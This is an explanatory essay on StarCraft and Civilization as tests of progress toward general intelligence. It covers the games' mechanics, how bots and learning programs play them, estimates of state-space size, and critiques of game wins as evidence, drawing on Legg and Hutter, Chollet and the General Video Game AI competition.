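# StarCraft and Civilization as tests of progress toward general intelligence

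## The two games and the terms needed to follow the evidence

StarCraft and Civilization are two long-running series of strategy video games. In StarCraft, first released by Blizzard Entertainment in 1998, players build bases and armies on one map at the same time and try to destroy each other. A match usually ends within half an hour. In Civilization, which the designer Sid Meier began in 1991, each player leads a people from prehistory to the near future, turn by turn, over many hours. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted both games because people find them hard and because a computer can run them thousands of times and record who won. Some researchers also treated a win over strong human players as a sign of progress toward general intelligence.

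General intelligence usually means the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. An adult who can cook, keep accounts and learn a new card game in an evening has a good deal of it. A pocket calculator has none, because it can only do arithmetic. People disagree about how wide the range has to be.

Games had served as such signs before. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using much chess knowledge that its makers had put in by hand. From 2013 to 2015 the London laboratory DeepMind showed that a single learning method could master many old Atari console games. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, then beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four to one. Just before the match with Lee, *AlphaGo and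 AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) described the field's advances as "general approaches for building narrow systems". The methods carried over from game to game, but AlphaGo itself could play only Go. On this view, the field still lacked transfer, the use of something learned on one task to do better at another.

After Go and poker, researchers turned to real-time strategy games, according to *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* (Šustr, Malý and Čertický, 2018). In these games, all players gather resources, build and fight at the same time instead of taking turns. StarCraft was the most popular of them.

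A milestone is a single announced achievement, such as AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, that people take as a sign of progress. A benchmark is a repeatable test that scores different systems in the same way. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games, is a benchmark, and Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, credit it with making scores comparable across publications. Milestones are harder to interpret because so much depends on what went into them. Brundage pointed out that the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program had reported using, so some of its lead may have come from hardware rather than better ideas. Other researchers can rerun a benchmark and change one ingredient at a time, though they learn only about what its designers chose to score. StarCraft and Civilization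 have each served as both milestones and benchmarks.

### A match of StarCraft

In the usual competitive match, two players start out of each other's sight, each with a main building and a few workers. The workers mine crystals, called minerals, and later collect vespene gas from geysers. Everything costs minerals, and the more advanced units and buildings also cost gas. Early decisions are mostly about growth, because a new worker costs minerals now but brings in more later. According to Blizzard's guide for players, one mineral cluster can typically use no more than three workers, and every cluster eventually runs out. A player who wants a steady income therefore has to build and defend new bases. Each player also has a supply limit on the number of units and has to keep spending minerals to raise it.

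The player spends this income on buildings. Some train soldiers, some research improvements, and many unlock later options. Players call this chain of prerequisites the technology tree. For example, a player who wants tanks needs a barracks and then a factory. The money for the factory could have bought soldiers immediately, so a player who advances through the tree quickly is weak for a while.

Whether that is safe depends on the opponent, but the fog of war hides enemy units everywhere except near the player's own. To find out what is coming, a player has to scout by sending a worker or another cheap unit across the map. If the scout spots buildings that produce aircraft, the player has a minute or two to prepare anti-aircraft weapons. Opponents exploit this reliance on scouting. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, a 2021 paper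 on StarCraft II, mentions feigned strategies and the denial of scouting information among the usual mind games.

*Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (Helmke, Kreymer and Wiegand, 2012) explains that experienced players time an attack for when a new technology or a larger army gives them an edge. Controlling units in a fight is called micromanagement, and running the economy and production is called macromanagement. Players do both at once, since their bases need attention during the battle. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings or when the opponent quits. Many games last 5 to 30 minutes, according to Helmke and colleagues, and some last an hour.

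StarCraft runs in real time, so speed matters. Players' speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). Vinyals and colleagues give a range of 30 to 300 APM for most people, increasing roughly with skill, and note that professionals often spike above 500. Hand speed doesn't limit a program, so when one beats a person, the win may come from better decisions, from faster or more precise clicking, or from both.

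Before the match, each player picks one of three races, which have entirely different units. The Terrans are humans with versatile, mostly conventional forces. The Protoss are an advanced alien species with a few strong, expensive units, while the insect-like Zerg rely on large numbers of cheap ones. Blizzard has balanced the races so that none has a built-in advantage, but each requires a different style of play. The three races make six possible pairings, so a program that has practised only Protoss against Protoss has experienced just one of the six.

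Research has used two versions of StarCraft. Brood War is the December 1998 expansion pack to the original game, and its name usually refers to the original and the expansion together. StarCraft II came out in July 2010. Matches follow the same outline in both versions, but Brood War makes the player do far more by hand. In the original, a player can select at most twelve units at once, according to the RPGClassics fan page *Differences between Starcraft For PC and Starcraft 64*. A player can also select only one building at a time, and new workers stand idle until someone orders them to mine. StarCraft II removed these chores. The *sc2 players guide to broodwar*, a forum guide for people going back to the old game, calls production in Brood War "infinitely harder" because players can't select several buildings at once.

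For programs, the two games differ in their interfaces. Brood War bots connect through BWAPI, a third-party programming interface, and can give orders to each unit directly, so the limits on selection hardly matter to them. Blizzard released an official interface for StarCraft II in 2017. DeepMind built a research tool on top of it, PySC2, which gives a program something close to a human player's screen and mouse.

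### A game of Civilization

A game of Civilization opens in about 4000 BC with a group of settlers on an unexplored map. The settlers build a city, and its people work the surrounding land. Food makes the population grow, production turns into buildings and units, and money pays for their upkeep. The player's first big choice is how fast to expand. More settlers mean more cities later, but while a city is producing settlers, it isn't producing soldiers or a library. For some years, players of Freeciv, the free version, found that the best plan was to cover the map with small cities as fast as possible. Freeciv's developers changed the costs in 2005 to end this.

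Cities also produce science, which the player uses to acquire technologies from a tree much larger than StarCraft's. Writing, for example, allows libraries, which speed up further research. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024) count 87 technologies, 68 kinds of building and 52 kinds of unit in the full game in *CivRealm*, a research environment that runs on Freeciv. The player therefore has more to decide each turn as the game goes on, and may go from managing one city at the start to a dozen by the end.

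Explorers eventually meet other civilizations, controlled by people or by the computer. Players can trade technologies, make peace, form alliances or go to war. One-on-one StarCraft has no such diplomacy because whatever helps one side hurts the other, whereas in Civilization two players can both gain from a deal at the expense of a third.

A Civilization player can win by conquering everyone else or by being first to send a spaceship to another star. Newer versions add victory through cultural influence or a vote of the world's nations. If nobody has won when the turns run out, the highest score wins. A sensible player keeps more than one route open and watches which ones rivals are taking.

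Qi and colleagues say a full game takes several hours to several days. They cite player statistics indicating that people learn to play reasonably well within 23 hours, which is typically four full games at most. This is a demanding standard for learning programs, which often need a great many games to play as well.

Research on "Civilization" covers several different games. Civilization IV (2005) still lets players stack whole armies on one square. Civilization V (2010) replaced the squares with hexagons and made units spread out, which turned troop placement into a puzzle of its own. Civilization VI (2016) also spread out cities, placing their buildings in districts across the map. Three students at Aarhus University in Denmark started work on Freeciv in November 1995 and released a playable version in January 1996. Its standard rules most closely resemble those of Civilization II (1996).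 Anyone may read and change Freeciv's code, so Qi and colleagues can generate new maps and alter the rules to test whether a program copes with a game it has not encountered before.

Two benchmarks from 2026 are both called *CivBench*. The one by Chen, Cheng and colleagues tests language models on Civilization V, while the other uses Civilization VI. Good play in one version does not necessarily mean good play in another.

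### How programs play

Any program that plays these games must deal with partial observability, which means that a player sees only part of the state of the game. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a program that was trained with the fog of war switched off. To let it play with the fog on, its developers added a scouting module that sent Overlords (flying Zerg units) to fixed points on the map and kept a running estimate of the enemy's numbers. A neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers are set by training on examples, then estimated where the unseen enemy units were.

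The other difficulty is the size of the action space, the set of all actions a player can choose from at one moment. To select a group of units in StarCraft II, a player drags a rectangle from one corner to the opposite one. On a coarse screen of 64 by 64 points, each corner can be in 4,096 places, so there are 4,096 × 4,096, or nearly 17 million, ways to drag the rectangle. This counts only the selection, not the orders the player can then give. Vinyals and colleagues put the total at about 10⁸ possible actions, and *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) puts it at about 10²⁶. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a single action.

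The oldest answer to both difficulties is the scripted bot, a program that plays by rules and search written by people, with little or no learning. For example, one rule might be to call the army home if enemy soldiers enter the base. *Steamhammer*, a Brood War bot of this kind, has a new version for a 2026 tournament. The computer opponent that ships with StarCraft II also follows handwritten rules. It has ten levels of difficulty, and at the top three it cheats by getting extra resources or seeing things a normal player could not. Vinyals and colleagues call its strategies narrow and easy to exploit, and Helmke and colleagues had earlier noted that such opponents react badly to a very early attack or to one from behind. A report that a program "beat the built-in AI" therefore means little without the level. The 2021 paper on training agents estimates that a newcomer needs only several hours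 of experience with such games to beat the "Medium" setting.

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of human games. Suppose a player in one recording has 150 minerals and builds a barracks. The network receives the situation just before this and predicts what the player will do. Training then adjusts the network to make "build a barracks" a more likely answer. Repeating this over many thousands of recordings can produce sensible play. But the network is trained to imitate people, including their mistakes, and training need not take into account whether the player won.

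In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. In one of the practice tasks that Vinyals and colleagues released, the program gets one point each time a soldier reaches a beacon. At first it gives orders at random. When the soldier happens to reach the beacon, training makes the orders that came before the point more likely. In a full match, the natural reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and it comes only at the end, after thousands of actions. The program must learn which of those actions mattered, a problem called credit assignment. A running score for the economy and army gives feedback sooner, but it matches winning only loosely, so a program can learn to raise the score without learning to win.

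Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponents are copies or past versions of the learner. If one version discovers that attacking with a few soldiers in the third minute wins games, later versions will lose to that attack until they learn to keep a guard at home. The early attack then stops working, and the learner has to find another strategy. The opponents get harder to beat as the learner improves, without a human teacher. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's later StarCraft II program, also combined the two.

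A language-model agent instead uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model has learned from huge amounts of text, which may include strategy guides, but it may never have played a game. To play, it needs a harness, the software that shows it the game and carries out its actions. The harness might report that settlers are by a river with no rival in sight. The model answers with a command to found a city, and the harness passes the command to the game. *CivBench*, for Civilization VI, has a harness that describes the screen in words and gives the model 76 tools to call. One game takes more than 300 turns and thousands of calls. In *LLM-PySC2*, Li, Ni and colleagues built a harness for StarCraft II that translates between the game and text in both directions.

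A score from such a test measures the model and the harness together. If the harness doesn't report an approaching army, even a very good model won't defend against it, so the same model can look strong with one harness and weak with another. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the players in their tests as "agentic setups" rather than just models. Qi and colleagues point out that turn-based games suit language models because the models are slow to answer. A Freeciv turn can last until the model has chosen its move, whereas in a normal game of StarCraft the enemy keeps moving in the meantime.

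## The case for strategy games

Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, called on AI researchers to take up real-time strategy games in a short 2003 conference paper, "Real-time Strategy Games: A New AI Research Challenge". Buro and Furtak made the full argument a year later in "RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research". Programs already played some board games at a world-class level, but the computer opponents in real-time strategy games were still poor by human standards after more than ten years of such games.

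Part of the reason was commercial. Graphics sold games, so companies left only about 15 percent of processor time and memory for the computer opponent, and they gave researchers no way to connect their own programs. But Buro and Furtak saw another reason in the games themselves. In a typical board game, most moves affect the whole position, and a computer can outdo human planning by examining huge numbers of them. In a real-time strategy game, an order to one unit usually changes very little.

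Their example was a map from Warcraft II, an earlier Blizzard game. Trees seal each player into a corner, and a gold mine is in the middle. People soon realize they have to cut through the trees right away to claim the mine. The computer player started cutting only after it had run out of gold, and it lost. Felling one more tree is worth little except as a step in a plan, and the computer player had no such plan.

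### Abilities a player needs

The fog of war forces a player to act on guesses. Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (2013), distinguish between uncertainty about the map and uncertainty about the opponent's intentions. Good scouting reduces the first, but a player can only estimate intentions, using a model of how the opponent thinks. The player also needs memory. If a scout sees an aircraft factory and dies a second later, the player has to keep acting on that sighting for minutes. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, therefore put effective use of memory first among the abilities a StarCraft program would have to demonstrate.

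The benefits of early choices may also appear only much later. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of choosing which units to build, which may not matter until the armies meet. Qi and colleagues explain that in Civilization, a player who founds a city at once gets more resources at first, but one who explores and then settles on rich land may be far ahead in the long run. A player therefore needs to plan well ahead, and a learning program also has to solve the credit assignment problem. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis described that problem in a 2016 interview with Byford, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. Most Atari games award points for much of what the player does, whereas a Go program makes a hundred moves and then learns only whether it won, and in StarCraft the wait is even longer.

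Both StarCraft players act at the same time, and the game doesn't pause for either. Brood War updates 24 times a second, so a player could in principle give a new order every 42 milliseconds. Many orders also take time to carry out, and the situation may change before they are complete. In *Why StarCraft is the Perfect Battle Ground for Testing Artificial Intelligence*, David Churchill, who runs a yearly StarCraft competition for programs, says "if I'm not shooting you, you're shooting me." A person has to make good decisions quickly. A computer can easily act quickly without necessarily being intelligent, so Vinyals wanted programs to play within human limits on actions per minute.

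A Brood War player can have up to 200 units. Buro and Furtak argued that planning in orders as small as "move one step North" would take too much computation for any program. It would need to plan abstractly, in large steps such as taking the middle of the map, and then translate each step into orders for individual units. The translation is also difficult, because hundreds of units have to find paths around each other while keeping formation, and terrain affects every fight. In StarCraft, for instance, units on low ground can't see enemies on high ground.

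Players also plan on several time scales at once. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that a player changes strategy about every three minutes, tactics about every thirty seconds and how they handle individual units about every second. Strategy determines which army the player has, and so which tactics are possible. A skirmish may in turn reveal an enemy unit that makes the whole strategy pointless. Most bot programmers gave each level its own module, but the modules competed for the same minerals and soldiers, and getting them to work together became a separate research problem.

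StarCraft also has no single best strategy. *TorchCraft* (Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues, 2016), a paper about software that connects Brood War to machine-learning programs, compares the strengths of the units to rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's 2019 paper on AlphaStar, describes whole strategies as "cyclic" and "non-transitive". For example, an early attack may beat a player who spends everything on growth, a careful defence may beat the early attack, and growth may beat the careful defence. A strong player therefore has to work out what each opponent is doing and adapt. According to Buro and Furtak, people needed only a couple of games to find an opponent's weakness, and slow learning was among the worst shortcomings of the programs of the time.

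Buro and Furtak also listed collaboration, because several players can fight as a team. They had seen computer allies that failed to work out what their human partners intended and attacked at the wrong moment. Nine years later Ontañón and colleagues reported that researchers had not worked on this problem. Vinyals and colleagues then chose one-on-one matches for their StarCraft II work, so a program can win the standard contest without cooperating with another player.

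All of this reasoning starts from how people play. Buro and Churchill (2012), in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, attribute people's advantage over programs to spatial reasoning, long-range planning and reading the opponent. They hypothesize that powerful abstractions make these abilities possible. Even if they are right about people, a program might win by other means.

Early researchers also had more practical goals than general intelligence. Buro and Furtak had military training and battlefield decision support in mind, and thought there was a good chance of a strong autonomous command system "within a couple of years". They were too optimistic, at least about StarCraft, which people still played far better than programs in 2013.

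### How large the games are

Researchers often support the case by citing the size of a game's state space, the set of all situations that can arise in it. For Brood War, Ontañón and colleagues take a map of 128 by 128 squares, which gives each unit 16,384 possible places. With 400 units on the map, there are 16,384⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁸⁵, arrangements. Including each unit's health, energy and current orders would make the number larger, but the estimate also counts all units as different. If all 400 were identical, the figure would drop to about 10⁸¹⁷, which is still far more than for Go.

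The number of possible actions comes from a similar multiplication. A typical unit has 20 to 30 possible actions, but not all are available at every moment, so Ontañón and colleagues assume ten. A player with 50 units has 10⁵⁰ possible combinations of orders, and one with 200 units has 10²⁰⁰. A 25-minute game has about 36,000 moments at which a player can act. Raising the number of choices to the power of the number of moments gives a rough count of possible games. For chess, with about 35 choices and 80 moves, the result is around 10¹²³. For Brood War with 50 units, it is a 1 followed by about 1.8 million zeros.

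StarCraft II's 100 million actions come from a different count, which assumes that the program uses a mouse. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, start with more than 300 basic actions, compared with about 10 in an Atari game, and a small screen of 84 by 84 points. Nearly all of the total comes from selecting units by drawing a box around them. Each of two opposite corners can be at any of 7,056 points, and the player can replace the current selection or add to it, which gives 2 × 7,056², or 99.6 million, possibilities. Most of these boxes enclose the same units as many others, so the player has far fewer distinct choices.

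Qi and colleagues estimate the number of possible states and actions in Freeciv at the opening and late in the game. On turn 5, a player has two groups of settlers, two of workers and one explorer. Counting where they could be and what they could have built gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ states, with about 20,000 possible combinations of orders. Later the player may have 100 units and 50 cities. If each unit can stand on any of 1,000 squares, the units alone have 10³⁰⁰ arrangements. The choice of city sites multiplies this by 10⁵⁰. Each city may or may not have each of 20 improvements, which gives about a million combinations per city and another factor of 10³⁰⁰ for all 50, for a total of 10⁶⁵⁰ states. Ten options per unit give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of orders, and 20 things to produce in each city give 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. Multiplying these gives about 10¹⁶⁵, which Qi and colleagues round up to 10¹⁶⁶.

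The table sets these figures beside those that Ontañón and colleagues give for chess and Go.

| Game | Possible states | Choices at one moment |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 10⁵⁰ | about 35 |
| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ | 30 to 300 |
| Brood War | 10¹⁶⁸⁵ (unit positions only) | 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ |
| StarCraft II, played by mouse | – | 10⁸ |
| Freeciv, turn 5 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴ |
| Freeciv, late in the game | 10⁶⁵⁰ | 10¹⁶⁶ |

A large game is hard only if no simple rule picks out the good moves. Suppose two players each write down a number of up to a thousand digits, and the larger number wins. Each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ options but can play perfectly by writing a thousand nines. Freeciv's opening has far fewer states than chess, but where players put their first cities can shape the rest of the game.

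Once a game is too big to search completely, making it bigger doesn't necessarily make it harder. Chess is too big to search completely, and Deep Blue still beat Kasparov. StarCraft is also too big, and Ontañón and colleagues conclude that programs must simplify it before they can apply the usual search methods of board games.

Buro and Churchill agree that complexity "is not a convincing motivation" by itself. They were attracted by people's ability to outplay machines despite the complexity. That is a reason to study a game only while people stay ahead, and even then the game may not require new ideas. Barriga, Stanescu and Buro cite Arimaa, a board game that its makers designed to be hard for computers and easy for people. Programs took a decade to defeat the top players, but they did it with techniques already known from chess and Go.

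### What Civilization adds and lacks

To negotiate well in Civilization, a player has to work out what the other players want and whether they will keep their word. In the version that Qi and colleagues use, a treaty can include technologies, gold, cities or shared vision of the map, and players can also talk in a chat box. The set of players can change too, because conquest removes some and a revolt can create a new one mid-game. Over 100 turns, a useful ally may be eliminated or become the main threat.

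A Civilization player has to choose which kind of victory to pursue. An army that is useful for conquest may be wasted on a player who is building a spaceship, so a learning program has more trouble judging whether a position is good. Random events can upset any plan, and new maps and altered rules make it harder for a program to rely on memorized moves.

The game's ties to the real world are another attraction. Someone who has never played can guess that irrigation helps grow food or that a library helps research, and a language model can draw on the same written knowledge. This knowledge helps a newcomer get started, but there are also many arbitrary rules to learn. In the setup used by Qi and colleagues, for example, pirates invade once a player's score passes a certain threshold, which players wouldn't expect from reading history. Qi and colleagues therefore overstate the resemblance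 when they say that the rules "profoundly align" with the workings of human society.

Qi and colleagues compare their environment with others on nine features. Theirs has all nine, and StarCraft II has three. Since they chose the features, this isn't a neutral measure of difficulty. For example, the list omits time pressure, which turn-based Civilization lacks. Without time pressure, a result is easier to interpret in one respect, because a program can't win by acting fast, but the game doesn't test whether the program can make good decisions quickly.

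Civilization also has no professional scene comparable to StarCraft's, which makes it harder to judge how good a winning program is. Barriga and colleagues noted that after programs beat the best Arimaa players, it remained unclear whether the programs were strong or whether no human had yet understood the game deeply. They concluded that a game with many professionals is a more solid challenge. StarCraft has had professionals since the late 1990s, so a program that beats the best of them has beaten people who spent years looking for better ways to play.

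### Practical reasons for using games

Games appeal to researchers partly because they are convenient. A match has a clear winner, and researchers can run many copies at once, control the conditions precisely and share the same test with other laboratories. Researchers can also learn from people who play for fun. When DeepMind and Blizzard released their StarCraft II tools in August 2017, they included 65,000 recorded games and promised more than half a million within weeks. The online ladder ranks players by skill, so a program's results against them can show roughly how it compares with people.

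Vinyals and colleagues add that StarCraft was not designed by the researchers who use it as a test. Researchers who design their own test may unintentionally make it suit the program they are developing. Blizzard designed StarCraft to be difficult and interesting for people. Buro had begun building a game specifically for research in 2001, a free real-time strategy game called ORTS, which was used for yearly competitions from 2006 to 2009. Researchers quickly moved to StarCraft after BWAPI, an interface that lets programs play it, appeared in 2009. Buro and Churchill note that the interface made it easy to play programs against strong human players, which they considered ideal for measuring progress.

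Researchers still make choices that affect the difficulty. Vinyals and colleagues replaced StarCraft's 3D picture with simplified maps and built small practice tasks. Qi and colleagues let a Freeciv unit target only its own square or one of the eight around it, because allowing any square on the map would have created too many actions to manage. Two programs can therefore play under the same official rules but face rather different problems.

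In March 2016, on the morning after AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol, Byford asked Hassabis whether he would personally be interested in beating StarCraft. "Maybe," Hassabis answered. He said that DeepMind's aim was "not just to beat games" and that games mattered only as far as they were "useful as a testbed" for its algorithms, which the company eventually wanted to apply to large real-world problems. Groden (2016) quoted these remarks the next day in *Google’s Artificial Intelligence Project May Start Playing Video Games*.

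That November, DeepMind announced its work with Blizzard on StarCraft II. Vinyals called the game "a useful bridge to the messiness of the real-world" and wrote that the skills needed to play it well "could ultimately transfer to real-world tasks". If a game is a testbed, this transfer matters more than winning. By January 2019, however, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) described StarCraft as a "grand challenge" for AI research, and the company had a program that could beat professionals.

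## What a win could show about general intelligence

People draw three different conclusions from whether a program can win a hard game. The first is that winning is necessary for general intelligence, so a program that can't win isn't generally intelligent yet. The second is that winning is sufficient, because only a general intelligence could do it. The third is that the methods behind a win will work on other problems, even if the program itself can do nothing else.

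The claim that a general intelligence must be able to play these games holds only for a modest standard of play. Almost everyone who plays StarCraft would lose to a professional, but that doesn't mean they lack general intelligence. A general intelligence should be able to learn the rules and improve with practice, provided that it can act fast enough. A system that needs ten seconds for every decision might lose at StarCraft for that reason alone.

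The claim that a win is sufficient to show general intelligence is much stronger, and chess is the best-known case against it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) recalls that in 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities chess required, including reasoning, search, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. People do use all of these to play chess, but Deep Blue won with fast search and knowledge its makers had put in. One narrow program that wins is enough to refute the claim that winning shows general intelligence. The usual list of abilities that StarCraft requires has the same weakness, because a program might win without them.

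The methods behind a win can be useful for developing general intelligence even if the win is not enough to show that the program has it. Brundage made this distinction in 2016 by describing AlphaGo's methods as general and the program as narrow. Evidence that the methods are useful comes from what researchers later do with them, not from the match result.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence for any possible machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced a long list of psychologists' definitions to one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

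Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: anything that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game together with its opponent |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
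| V(μ, π) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The formula scores an agent in every environment, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the sum has to stay finite. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments because they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

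No environment gives a total reward of more than 1, so a single game can't add more than its own weight to the score. If the shortest description of StarCraft took 10,000 bits, which is only 1,250 bytes and surely too little for all its units and rules, its weight would be 2^(−10,000), or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. A player who always wins could score at most that much more from the game than one who always loses. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand.

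Legg and Hutter gave Deep Blue as an example of a system with very low universal intelligence, because it does extremely well in one complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. They compared it with a simple learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and takes a random action a tenth of the time. This learner would be hopeless at chess but would score higher than Deep Blue, because it would pick up easy regularities in a great many environments. They also noted that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

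Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The weights also depend on the reference machine, the imaginary computer on which the descriptions run. Someone could design a machine on which a one-bit program describes StarCraft, which would give the game a weight of one half. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, with a suitable machine, any one environment can determine almost all of an agent's score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, with a suitable choice of machine, any computable way of acting can come arbitrarily close to the top score. The claim that one game adds little therefore depends on using a machine that doesn't give that game a large weight.

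Researchers also disagree about how much weight complex environments have as a group. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though nearly all environments are more complex. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, respond to a similar worry by arguing that complex games are so numerous that their combined weight is substantial. The answer again depends on the reference machine, but under any ordinary choice of machine, a single game as complex as StarCraft has almost no weight.

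Alexander also proved a result that doesn't depend on weights. If an environment always responds in the same way to the same actions, then for any agent that does well in it, another agent can earn exactly the same reward while ignoring everything it observes, by repeating the first agent's actions from a list. In StarCraft, repeating the actions from one winning game would win again against a scripted opponent that never varied. Human opponents vary, so a win over them is better evidence. Researchers who use Atari games have dealt with the problem by making the game randomly repeat some of the player's actions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a way to stop programs from merely memorizing a sequence.

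### Chollet's argument about skill

François Chollet, then at Google, argued that even a high score on many games may measure the wrong thing. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that could have been used to learn many other things. We can't infer the same about a program, because it may have become good at chess in a completely different way.

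According to Chollet, developers can give a program skill in two ways. They can build in their own knowledge, as Deep Blue's makers did, or supply more training data, such as the recorded human games that AlphaStar learned from. As an extreme case, Chollet describes a program that stores a huge table of game situations, each with a good action, and looks up the closest match. If its developers can generate unlimited data, as they can for any video game, the program can in principle become good enough to beat anyone, but it would still be no better at handling anything unlike the table's entries.

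Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, a program for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat the world champions in April 2019, in a version of the game with 16 playable characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet called it "very brittle". That is a little harsh, since Canaan and colleagues report that it won 99.4 percent of its competitive public games. But one team beat it ten times in a row, so it evidently did not adapt to that team's play.

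Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A fair measurement has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from any it had encountered before. If one program reaches a given StarCraft rating after 50 games and another reaches it after 50 million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each game. Comparing programs with people is harder, because someone who learns Civilization in a weekend draws on years of everyday knowledge.

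Chollet also asks whether the program or its developers have seen the task before. A program may cope with a situation it never met in training only because its developers prepared it for that situation. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests, but in Chollet's view it was the developer who worked out how to solve such puzzles and wrote the method as code. A test of generality should therefore use tasks that neither the program nor its developers know in advance. An announced StarCraft match fails this condition completely. A new map or opponent makes the test somewhat better, but Chollet classes success on new examples of a known task as mere "robustness". He reserves "flexibility" for tasks such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

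This definition has critics too. *Universal Intelligence* had already illustrated the disagreement with a young child, who learns quickly but can do much less than an adult. People who care about learning may call the child more intelligent, and people who care about present ability may choose the adult. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is just efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to ARC, the set of abstract visual puzzles that Chollet built from his definition to test intelligence. A program might be good at that kind of puzzle without being good at much else, and Chollet made the same objection to chess and StarCraft. Neither criticism justifies inferring general intelligence from success at one game.

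### One agent, many games

Schaul and colleagues had proposed a practical alternative in 2011, which was to keep using games but test the same agent on many of them. Someone would first create a compact language for describing games. A computer would then draw games at random, favouring those with short descriptions to imitate Legg and Hutter's weights. The agent would get a fixed amount of time for each game and could spend as much of it as it liked practising before declaring itself ready. Only the games it played after that would count. Averaging the results would give a rough estimate of the agent's general ability at games, and testing it on more games would make the estimate more accurate.

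One objection was that most randomly drawn games would be pointless. Schaul and colleagues answered that this would do little harm, because every reasonable agent would win the trivial games and every agent would lose the impossible ones, leaving the interesting games to decide the ranking.

The General Video Game AI competition put much of this idea into practice from 2014, though people designed its games. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *General Video Game AI* that some of the competition's organizers had seen the problem with contests built around one game. In a car-racing contest that ran for more than five years, programs got faster mainly because entrants added more and more engineering specific to that game. The new competition prevented such engineering by keeping the test games secret until entrants had submitted their programs.

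The games are small and two-dimensional, in the style of old arcade games. A typical test set has ten games with five levels each. The programs receive the score, the positions of the objects and a list of available actions, but not the rules. They have 40 milliseconds to choose each move. In the "planning" version, they can also use a simulator to see what an action would lead to. In the "learning" version, they have no simulator and must learn by playing.

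The results were poor compared with what programs had achieved on single games. Even the best planning programs rarely won more than about half of the games in a competition set. One researcher gave a standard search method up to 30 times as much computing time, and it improved only slightly, so speed was not the main obstacle. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that different programs were best at different games.

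The learning version was harder still. In 2018 its organizers published three games in advance, with two practice levels for each, and kept each game's other three levels secret. The two submitted programs did about as well as random play. One of the organizers' sample programs, of the type that DeepMind had used on Atari games, scored 61.5 on a secret level that closely resembled a practice level, but −1 and 0.3 on the next two levels of the same game. Its best score alone would have given the false impression that it had learned the game.

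Secret games don't fully prevent tailoring, because entrants still know what kind of game to expect. The most successful program, YOLOBOT, won four editions. It checked whether a game involved chance and chose between two search methods accordingly. In a separate study, researchers disturbed the conditions that entrants had counted on, for example by sometimes ignoring the program's chosen move. Strong programs, including YOLOBOT, then did badly, and the simple sample programs that came with the software rose to the top. Small arcade games also test only a small part of what people can do, so a program that won them all would still need testing on other tasks.

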